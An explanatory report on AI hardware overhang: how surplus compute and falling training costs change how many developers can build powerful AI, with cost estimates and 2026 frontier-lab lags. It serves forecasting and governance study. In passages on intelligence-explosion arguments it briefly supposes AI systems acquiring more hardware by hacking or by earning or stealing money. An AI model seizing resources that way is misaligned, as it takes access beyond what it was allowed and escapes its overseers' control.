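# Hardware overhang, the number of AI developers, and whether leading labs should stockpile compute

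## What a hardware overhang is and how one forms

A hardware overhang is a situation in which far more computing hardware is available than powerful AI needs when someone first develops the software for it. Forecasters took up the idea in arguments about speed, because one working system could be copied many times almost at once if the machines already existed. The surplus also affects who can build such systems. If powerful AI needs only a small part of the world's hardware, many organisations may be able to build it, and many competitors may take more risks than one or two would. This raises the question of whether anyone, such as a leading AI company, should buy the hardware before others do.

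### Compute

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic, and they rate hardware by how many it performs per second. Most AI work runs on GPUs, chips that perform many operations at once.

AI models need compute both to be trained and to run. Training compute is used once to produce the model, as a program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running compute, which practitioners call inference, is the number of operations per second that one copy of the finished model needs to work. Developers commonly train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while a running copy needs only a few dozen, according to *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing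 and AI.

Developers can trade training compute for running compute, but only over a few factors of ten. Extra training can produce a smaller model that takes less compute to run. A model with less training can compensate by reasoning at length before it answers, or by producing many answers from which a checker picks the best, but each use then takes more compute. Epoch AI models output as proportional to I × T<sup>c</sup>, where T is training compute, I is running compute, and c is somewhere around 1, though its value is quite uncertain. If c is exactly 1, a developer who trains with a tenth of the compute needs ten times as much running compute for the same output.

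The capability a developer can get from a given budget depends on price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Price-performance is the number of operations that a dollar of hardware buys. It is usually calculated by dividing a chip's speed by its purchase price, but *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that this omits the costs of electricity, cooling, set-up and administration. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute the best known techniques need to reach a given performance. When either improves, a fixed level of capability costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect).

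### Surplus and scarcity

Most later writers start from the definition in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a short reference page by a group that researches the future of AI. There is an overhang if, by the time the software for powerful AI exists, there is already enough hardware to run many such systems. Owners could switch that hardware to AI, so there would probably be many powerful systems soon after the first. The page also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive. The first powerful AI is then very expensive to run, and such systems stay rare.

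*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines C<sub>phys</sub>(t) as the compute that existing infrastructure can support at time t, and C<sub>req</sub>(x,t) as the compute that capability x requires at that time. An overhang at x means that C<sub>phys</sub> is many times C<sub>req</sub> when the software for x arrives. New chips and data centres raise C<sub>phys</sub>, and better algorithms lower C<sub>req</sub>.

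An overhang can therefore form slowly or all at once. Suppose price-performance doubles every two years, and the software arrives ten years after a given budget could first have paid for enough hardware. The same budget now buys 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, times what the system needs. If the software also needs only a tenth of the compute that people had expected, the surplus is 320-fold, and a single idea has contributed the equivalent of more than six years of hardware progress. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Computing Overhang* defines the term only by the sudden route, in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than older ones did.

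### The argument of 2010

Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute set out the reasoning behind the idea of a hardware overhang at a philosophy and computing conference in Munich in October 2010. They were discussing the "singularity", which they used to mean an intelligence explosion in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improvement speeds up the next.

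Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, began with a forecast made by several earlier writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec. These writers expected hardware to improve exponentially, making processing power beyond that of a human brain cheap within several decades. They thought somebody would probably write the software within two decades after that, so human-level AI should exist before 2060.

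The weak step in the argument is from cheap hardware to better software. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of the talk, Sandberg reports that faster hardware had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but that in many fields it was only fairly weakly linked to AI performance, and software had often brought bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable leap in machine intelligence. One explanation is that AI progress depends on rare insights that extra staff cannot speed up. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match a thousand people working for ten, since each experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next.

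How fast AI can expand after the first human-level system depends on which input was scarce. If hardware is the limit, researchers know roughly how to build such a system but are waiting for a big enough computer. The first one will appear as soon as the largest computer anyone can afford is just able to run it, and it will use nearly all of that computer, leaving almost no capacity for a second copy. AI can then expand only as fast as new hardware arrives, at about the pace of Moore's law, the long-standing tendency of chips to double in density about every two years.

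If software is the bottleneck instead, hardware passes the point at which it could support a human-level system without anyone noticing, because nobody knows how to write one. Chips keep improving for years. When the missing insight comes, the hardware is far more powerful than the task requires, so the builders can immediately run many copies, a faster version, or a larger one. Sandberg concluded, counterintuitively, that optimists about software should expect human-level AI to arrive early and expand gradually, while pessimists should expect it to arrive late and expand very suddenly. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival. The sudden version also worried him more, since society would be unprepared and the advantage of being first would tempt developers to compromise on safety. He even suggested deliberately slowing Moore's law, though he had little hope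 that anyone would want to.

Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, restated the case and explained where the copying would stop. The number of AIs would grow to fill the available hardware, either because owners would keep buying computation until one more AI would earn less than it costs to run, or because the AIs would acquire machines in other ways, such as hacking. In the most extreme scenarios, a small team takes a system from unimpressive to vastly superhuman within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, recalls that such scenarios were common a decade or two earlier.

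All of this assumes that the software arrives nearly complete. *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group's discussion of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, raises a good objection. If hardware is cheap, useful, and able to substitute to some extent for good software, the builders would already have been using a lot of it to improve mediocre systems, and little surplus would remain when they reached human level. One participant replied that the right method might not work at all until suddenly it does, but conceded that this only moves the difficulty to explaining the jump. Another reply was that an AI could earn or steal the money for more hardware, which the same participant thought suited a handful of people in a basement better than a large government project.

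Events since then have mostly fit the objection. Developers spent more compute on each generation of models, and the models got better, rather than leaving machines idle until someone had an insight. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) gives reasons why hardware and software are hard to separate. Faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner, and better software lets a program spread its work over more machines. A world in which only software or only hardware holds AI back is a limiting case, useful for seeing the direction of each one's effect.

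Modern training also invalidates one half of the 2010 argument, that Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited builders have no surplus because running a single system takes all their hardware. Training a model now takes far more hardware than running one copy of it, and that hardware is free for other work once training ends. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* uses the example of Llama 3 70B, a language model that Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. One such GPU can produce about 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second with a model of that size, so the cluster could run about 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens per second each (24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40). If the ratio held for a human-level system, its developer would have a very large surplus as soon as training finished, even if it had spent every available dollar to build the system.

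The ratio might not hold. A developer racing to be first has good reason to use methods that save compute in training but require more to run the model, so the earliest copies could each need a lot of compute. The hardware may also already be in use. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* considers a company that spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on serving its users. If it trained with ten times as much, it could serve them equally well with a tenth of the running compute, for a total of 20 units instead of 101. Companies that keep costs down should therefore use similar amounts of compute for training and for serving users, and a company with many customers can run a million copies for itself only by taking hardware away from those customers.

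### One term, several meanings

People often mean different things by the phrase. *Taboo “compute overhang”* describes asking friends to define it and getting a range of answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this definition useless. That criticism is fair, because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the statement means nothing until someone specifies the methods. The post recommends dropping the term or defining it at every use. Three of its meanings are relevant to who can build powerful AI.

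One meaning, used by AI Impacts, is spare hardware that could run many copies of an AI system. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to a reader on the AI Impacts blog, thought this usage had become less common. He still saw why the gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it deserves notice, because a single training run could give anyone who holds the weights bulk use of a capability that nobody had before. He doubted that small changes in the gap should affect anyone's decisions, and thought the cost of running a model mattered more.

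Others mean room to scale up the largest training run quickly, which *Taboo “compute overhang”* considers the best candidate if the term must have one definition. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, also by Stein-Perlman, measures it in orders of magnitude, so a lab whose biggest run so far took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and which could soon manage 10<sup>28</sup>, has an overhang of two. This measure depends on what counts as "soon". Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that developers can often rent hundreds or a few thousand GPUs almost at once, enough for a run of about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. A developer that wanted to invest some $300 billion in compute would have to wait the four to five years it takes to build a new chip factory from scratch. So a small developer may have plenty of room to grow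 quickly while the largest has little. Even with enough money and chips, a lab that skips a size will probably get less from the larger run, because labs learn from each run how to do the next.

The third meaning comes up in debates about pausing AI. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that governments then lift completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends developers can immediately train with far more compute than before, and capabilities jump towards the old trend line. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* estimated that a three-year pause would give 64 times the compute per dollar, assuming three chip generations, each four times better than the last. That estimate is generous, because the consumer chips in the example have come out roughly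 two years apart. There is little historical evidence for such a jump. AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress and found one partial match, the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 and rose rapidly from 1963 once drivers could fit jet engines developed for aircraft. AI would also fit this pattern poorly, because it accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips, so a ban would probably slow chip progress too.

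These meanings have different implications for the number of developers. An overhang lets more organisations build powerful AI only if rivals can get enough compute to train their own models. Spare hardware for running models does not have this effect. If one company runs a million copies of a model on its cluster, there is still only one developer, unless the company publishes the weights or someone steals them. The distinction hardly arose in the 2010 picture, where the only compute needed to have a system was the compute needed to run it. For trained models, the surplus must be large relative to training compute, and many buyers must be able to get it.

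A developer that can put a million running copies of its AI to work on further research may pull further ahead before anyone else catches up. The advantage of buying hardware early depends on how quickly rivals could scale up. A stockpile helps little if they can rent the same chips next week, but a great deal if they face a four-year wait. The pause meaning of "overhang" applies when someone proposes holding back AI training while chips keep improving, or argues that developers should use hardware now so that less of it is waiting later.

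## How cheaper computing increases the number of able developers

The cost of training an AI model to a fixed standard can fall very quickly. Training a program to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) built a simple model of how such falls affect leading organisations and those behind them.

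### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model, a developer invests i dollars in training. Price-performance turns the dollars into a number of operations, b = f<sub>h</sub>(i), and algorithmic efficiency turns the operations into performance, p = f<sub>a</sub>(b). Putting one inside the other gives:

p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i))

Performance is something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word in text it has not seen. Capabilities are what the model can do as a result, such as solve coding problems. They can appear abruptly even when performance improves smoothly.

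Both functions improve over time. Besides letting smaller organisations in (the access effect), this gives a developer that spends as much as before a better model (the performance effect). On a graph of performance against investment, the two effects describe the same shift of the curve, with access measured as movement to the left and performance as movement up. Whatever lets newcomers in therefore normally also improves what the leaders can build. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated both effects from published models, with very wide ranges. On its scale of capability, the estimated yearly gain from a fixed compute budget ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units, with a median of about 0.4.

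Pilz, Heim and Brown illustrate their model with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, who each spend a constant amount. At first, none of them can train an AI model with a certain ability, "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large investor is training models well beyond X.

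How long other developers wait to reach X after the leader depends on their budgets and on how fast the cost of X falls. If the cost falls by a factor of r every year, a developer with 1/k of the leader's budget is log k ÷ log r years behind the leader in reaching X. At r = 2, a developer with a tenth of the budget is 3.3 years behind, and at r = 10 it is one year behind. A faster fall in cost therefore adds able developers sooner and shortens the leader's lead.

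### Why the largest spenders usually come first

Leading developers keep increasing their spending. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the cost of training the most advanced models grows 3.5-fold a year. Although last year's capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, the newest ones become more expensive to develop, so only a few organisations can afford to train the next most advanced models.

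There is good evidence that spending on compute keeps leading labs ahead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to separate the contributions of training compute, methods shared across the field, and each developer's own techniques. Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The top model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared methods made compute only 7.5 times as effective. Some of the compute figures for commercial models are outside guesses, but scale still dominated when these were excluded. The paper also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the result may be less true of newer systems.

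The largest spender loses its advantage when extra performance stops being useful, a point that Pilz, Heim and Brown call a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have barely improved them since. Cheaper computing still helps developers below the ceiling (the access effect), so they catch up with the leader. The leader may still keep its customers, for instance because it has built its model into products that people already use. It may also keep most of the profit in contests such as automated trading, where being slightly better than an opponent is enough.

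*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that even AI companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage in capabilities. This would happen even without a hard ceiling on capabilities, because each further multiplication of compute improves a language model's predictions by less.

That conclusion depends on how one measures capability. A score that cannot exceed 100% will show convergence regardless of how models compare outside the test. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which extends the argument, contrasts such scores with the time horizon, which has no upper limit. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Even on this measure, letting a model do more computation on each task has so far brought sharply diminishing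 returns. If capabilities do converge, a leader's budget gives it less protection, and later developers will have systems nearly as powerful as its own.

A developer that spends less can also win if it knows something the leader does not. The equation gives every developer the same f<sub>a</sub>, but real developers differ a great deal. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some get up to 61 times as much out of each operation as others, and that even within one company, a model near the top of the range is 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. A developer ten times as efficient as the leader could match it on a tenth of the budget. But these differences matter most among smaller models, and the estimates may overstate some developers' efficiency. Nvidia and Microsoft rank almost equally at the top, and Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic text, written by other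 AI models, which can prepare a model very well for exam-style tests.

### A worked count of able developers

To illustrate what an overhang adds, suppose that training powerful AI takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations and a dollar buys 10<sup>18</sup>, so training costs $1 billion. Suppose also that five organisations can afford this, and that each tenfold fall in cost multiplies the number that can afford it by ten.

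If someone finds the method now, five organisations can use it. If price-performance doubles every two years, hardware becomes ten times cheaper in 6.6 years, since 2<sup>3.3</sup> is about 10. Training would then cost $100 million, and if someone found the method only at that point, fifty organisations could use it at once. The assumed doubling rate may be slightly slow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. Epoch AI finds almost the same rate for AI chips since 2023, which gives a tenfold gain in 5.8 years.

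Fifty organisations can eventually build the system in both cases. After the early discovery, five can build it at first and the other forty-five become able to over more than six years, which gives the first five time to learn how the technology behaves and governments time to respond. The overhang removes this interval when the discovery comes late, because all fifty can start as soon as they learn the method.

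The figure of fifty depends heavily on how budgets are distributed. A more general rule is N = 5 × (C ÷ $1 billion)<sup>−a</sup>, where N is the number of able developers, C is the cost of training, and a determines how quickly N grows as that cost falls. The example sets a at 1. A tenfold fall in cost gives 16 able developers if a is 0.5, and 158 if it is 1.5. Budgets may also be clustered. If five organisations can each pay $1 billion and no others can pay more than $50 million, the first tenfold fall adds no developers.

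Budgets can also grow. Investors and governments will pay much more for a method they know works than for a gamble, so a count of able developers based on today's budgets is probably too low. But fifty buyers who want chips in the same month may push up the price.

### What faster algorithmic progress does

The analysis so far has considered only improvements in hardware. The newest estimate of algorithmic progress, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Tadepalli was mainly interested in the efficiency of running a finished model, and gave that half the weight and divided the rest among three estimates of training efficiency.

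Estimates for training alone tend to be higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a fixed capability tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a 60-fold reduction a year, or a halving every two months, based on the least compute that any model has used to reach each level of capability.

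The table applies these rates to the example, starting from a discovery that costs $1 billion to use. Hardware price-performance still doubles every two years.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Time for the cost to fall tenfold | Able developers two years after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 years | 10 |
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli) | 1.8 years | about 60 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 10 months | 1,000 |
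| 60-fold (MIRI) | 6 months | 36,000 |

The figures show that, if algorithms improve this fast, the price of hardware soon stops limiting the number of developers. The last two results are implausible as forecasts, because fewer than 36,000 organisations have the staff to train an advanced model and the rule about budgets cannot hold for budgets that small.

Before a method is discovered, chips keep getting cheaper, but nobody can refine the method itself. Some general techniques would carry over to it, such as ways to clean data or keep a large cluster busy. If all algorithmic progress carried over, 6.6 years at Tadepalli's rate would cut the cost more than 400-fold, on top of the tenfold saving from hardware, but probably much less would. The number of able developers on the first day therefore depends mainly on hardware, and the speed at which others join them depends mainly on algorithms.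 That growth may be uneven. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in a shorter conference version of their paper, note that algorithms usually improve through separate innovations, so a single good idea could add a whole group of able developers at once.

The fast rates may also overstate what small developers gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations that help more as compute grows. One was replacing older networks, called LSTMs, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Tadepalli estimates from the same research that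 only about 2.6-fold of a nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale.

If so, large spenders get most of the benefit, and each further tenfold fall in cost may take longer than the one before, because the same innovations help less in smaller training runs. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> operations and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger.

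Mertens and colleagues also found that the compute needed to reach a modest exam score fell 50-fold in about two years among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers. However, the model that set the 50-fold record, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, is a shrunken version of a larger one, and its compute figure appears to cover only the shrinking. A developer with no larger model to start from could not have made it with so little compute.

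### What money for hardware does not buy

The $1 billion in the example pays for only one successful training run. Real developers spend most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI do so, though these two Chinese companies could in principle copy what others have worked out. A newcomer without a complete recipe needs to spend several times the price of the final run, unless it gets lucky.

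Large-scale training also requires skilled people. It is hard to spread one training run over tens of thousands of chips without leaving many of them idle, and some ideas that look good in small tests fail in large ones. Most people with this experience work for the leading labs, which pay them well to stay. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, one of the strongest Chinese developers. Epoch AI thinks the labs with the most compute probably also have the best researchers, and points out that many of the most notable innovations came from labs with a lot of compute. For example, OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models and reasoning models.

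Data is a growing expense. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite a forecast that developers could run out of high-quality text by 2026, though better algorithms also learn more from the same text. Developers have since moved from raw web pages towards heavily processed and synthetic data, and towards environments built for models to learn in by trial and error. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data of all kinds. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. If so, a newcomer who has read every published paper could still lack the data that does much to make modern training cheap.

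Leading labs have also become secretive. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips, which their internal teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than outside customers do. In the equation, a leader may have a better f<sub>a</sub> and f<sub>h</sub> as well as a larger i.

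Of the fifty organisations that can afford the hardware in the example, perhaps only ten could use it well. If the other forty lack only one secret, a single leak would make them all able developers at once. A shortage of experienced engineers would hold them back for much longer.

### Ways around the barriers

Methods spread through papers, staff who change jobs, and the knowledge that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's program, RoseTTAFold, scored 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other labs produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching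 up* describes a repeating cycle in which one lab jumps ahead and the others work out how it did so and catch up.

Copying probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Leaders also read their rivals' papers and hire their staff, so they learn from followers too. A follower that learned every detail of a leader's model on the day of its release would still need months to train its own, and the leader would keep making progress during that time.

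Followers can also imitate a rival's model by training their own on its answers to a large number of questions, which practitioners loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which might come to 100 billion tokens. That would be plenty, since DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass on much of its R1 model's reasoning ability to smaller models.

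Smaller copies lose more of the original model's ability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that imitation narrows a compute gap several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but not tenfold. Imitation also requires someone else to have built the original and to let the follower use it, so a leader can prevent it by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to chosen customers.

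When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware to run the model gains its capabilities without having to train it. The developer cannot take the weights back or enforce any safeguards. A person who downloads a model is not an able developer, since they could not have trained it, but they can modify it and train it further at a small part of the original cost. The best open-weight models were on average only four months behind the best closed ones in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

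Theft can also spread the knowledge needed to build capable models. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect that rival companies, states or major terrorist groups may try to steal the parameters of the most capable models. Stolen parameters give a thief only one model, but the training code and notes on what failed could save years of experiments, after which the thief would need only hardware. Cheaper hardware makes this knowledge more useful to steal, because more potential thieves could afford to use it.

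### Very many people able to build unsafe AI

Asya Bergal's short AI Impacts post *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020) describes scenarios in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Bergal was extrapolating from the machine learning of the time, in which large organisations did most of the leading work and smaller teams soon reproduced it with dramatically fewer resources. She suspected that people worried more about races between a few powerful actors, and asked whether scenarios with many developers deserved attention.

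She thought the scenario particularly likely under these conditions:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Software holds AI progress back more than compute does.
- The compute available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is more of a straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI is.
- Organisations cannot keep software secret for long, because their security is poor or because others will go as far as extortion to get information out of researchers.

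The argument depends most on whether safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones. If they were equally easy to build, a large number of developers would be much less alarming, although some might still misuse their systems. If safety takes extra years of research, cheaper computing keeps increasing the number of able developers during those years, and a responsible developer that waits does not stop the price from falling for everyone else.

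The condition about software describes the overhang itself, and the evidence on it is less favourable to the scenario. The comparison of 809 models showed that compute has largely determined who leads. If only the world's largest cluster can train a system when it first appears, ordinary people cannot train it until the cost falls, so the scenario depends on how fast that happens. To fall from $1 billion to $10,000, which many individuals could afford, the cost must drop 100,000-fold. That would take about 33 years with hardware progress alone, nine years if algorithms also improved at Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold a year, and a little over four years if they improved at Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year. These calculations assume that the rates hold throughout, which the research on scale gives some reason to doubt.

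Bergal noted that the AI field had strong norms of openness, and worried that they would last because secretive organisations have trouble recruiting. The leading labs have since stopped publishing most of their methods and still hire whomever they want. Yet their followers remain only months behind, so secrecy has not given the labs a long lead. Most of those followers are well-funded companies, however, so their success is weak evidence of what an individual could do.

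She also mentions a scenario in which someone does build safe AGI first, but it cannot protect the world from the unsafe systems that others build soon afterwards. Whether it could protect the world would depend on the kind of attack. Pilz, Heim and Brown think that a leader's stronger models might find and fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Biological attacks may be harder to defend against, since even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

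As the cost of computing fell, governments would find it harder to regulate AI through compute. Rules that cover training runs above a certain size, or that require owners of large clusters to report how they use them, depend on dangerous models needing large clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers could eventually train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer GPU were ever enough, controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

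## How many developers are able today, and how much hardware is spare

The worked example in the previous section began with five organisations that could afford to train powerful AI. There are also about five leading AI companies in 2026, but the count depends on how good a company's model has to be to qualify. Only one or two companies can match the best model at a given moment, while many more can match the best model from a year earlier.

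### The leading developers

Developing a leading general-purpose model now costs several billion dollars, and only five companies have been able to spend that much, according to the software engineer Steve Newman in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (May 2026). They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Newman thought only OpenAI and Anthropic were getting results for their money. He called Meta's AI efforts dysfunctional and xAI unimportant, and he cited an informal survey of preferred AI coding tools in which fewer than 1% of respondents chose Google's Gemini.

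These companies are closer together on test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one number. In Epoch AI's scores for spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 159 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 156 and Meta's Muse Spark had 155. Three Chinese companies were within ten points of the top. Moonshot had 152, and Alibaba and Zhipu AI had 150 each. The uncertainty around each score spans more than ten points, so the exact order means little. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

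Google and Meta belong in the count because the overhang argument depends more on a developer's ability to train a model than on its popularity with programmers. In the spring of 2026, eight points on the index corresponded to about four months of progress. By that measure, four developers were within about two months of the best public model, and at least seven were within about five months. The real gaps may be larger, because public scores leave out models that companies haven't released to the public. When Newman wrote, Anthropic's engineers were using a model called Mythos that outsiders could get only for cybersecurity work.

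More developers have reached the scale of GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Several come from the same companies, so they represent fewer than 33 developers. Where a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores.

### What the largest training runs cost

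The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's run for Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest run of late 2026 used about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but the leading labs no longer publish the numbers needed to confirm this.

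Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with a simple formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100 GPU, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for this kind of work. At $2 per H100 per hour, training Grok 4 would have cost about $800 million with 35% utilisation and $1.9 billion with 15%, which is at the low end of what Denain and Wu assume for the companies they studied.

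Estimates that spread the purchase price of the hardware over its working life are a little lower. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. This includes hardware and energy during the run but not salaries. In an earlier study that included staff, Epoch AI put hardware at 47–67% of development costs, research staff at 29–49% and energy at 2–6%. It projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which still looks about right.

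Staying at the frontier costs much more than a single training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. It expected to spend about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

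Following a few months behind is far cheaper. Denain and Wu took figures from MiniMax's and Zhipu AI's Hong Kong stock exchange listing documents. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Zhipu AI spent $216 million, together less than OpenAI had spent on its final runs. Zhipu AI was still within ten points of the leader in the spring of 2026. MiniMax rents all of its research compute, so it did not need to buy a cluster.

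Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share of their compute into final training runs, because they can skip experiments that leading companies have already done. The share was 23% at MiniMax, 12% at Zhipu AI and 10% at OpenAI. Excluding its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. These figures cover only three companies and have wide error margins, so they don't show whether the expectation is right.

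Followers also need less compute for the training run. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Grok 4 had six months earlier, with an estimated 86 times less training compute. The comparison favors Moonshot because Grok 4 was inefficient for its size; OpenAI's GPT-5 beat it a month later with about an eighth of the compute. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. Even so, nearly all well-funded companies could afford a run of about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which costs about $10 million by the formula above.

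### How far the followers trail

Researchers express a lag in months by taking the best following model's score and finding when a leading model first reached it. The four-month lag for open-weight models is an average over many kinds of test, and the lag is usually longer on narrower tests. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months.

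CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two whose questions the developers could not have seen. Those two probably explain part of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate of four months, since developers can prepare a model for public tests. Newman likewise thinks Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in real use.

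Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Every model to lead the index over that period was American. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag largely measure the same companies. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese developers were reaching the front of their domestic field and of open-weight AI worldwide.

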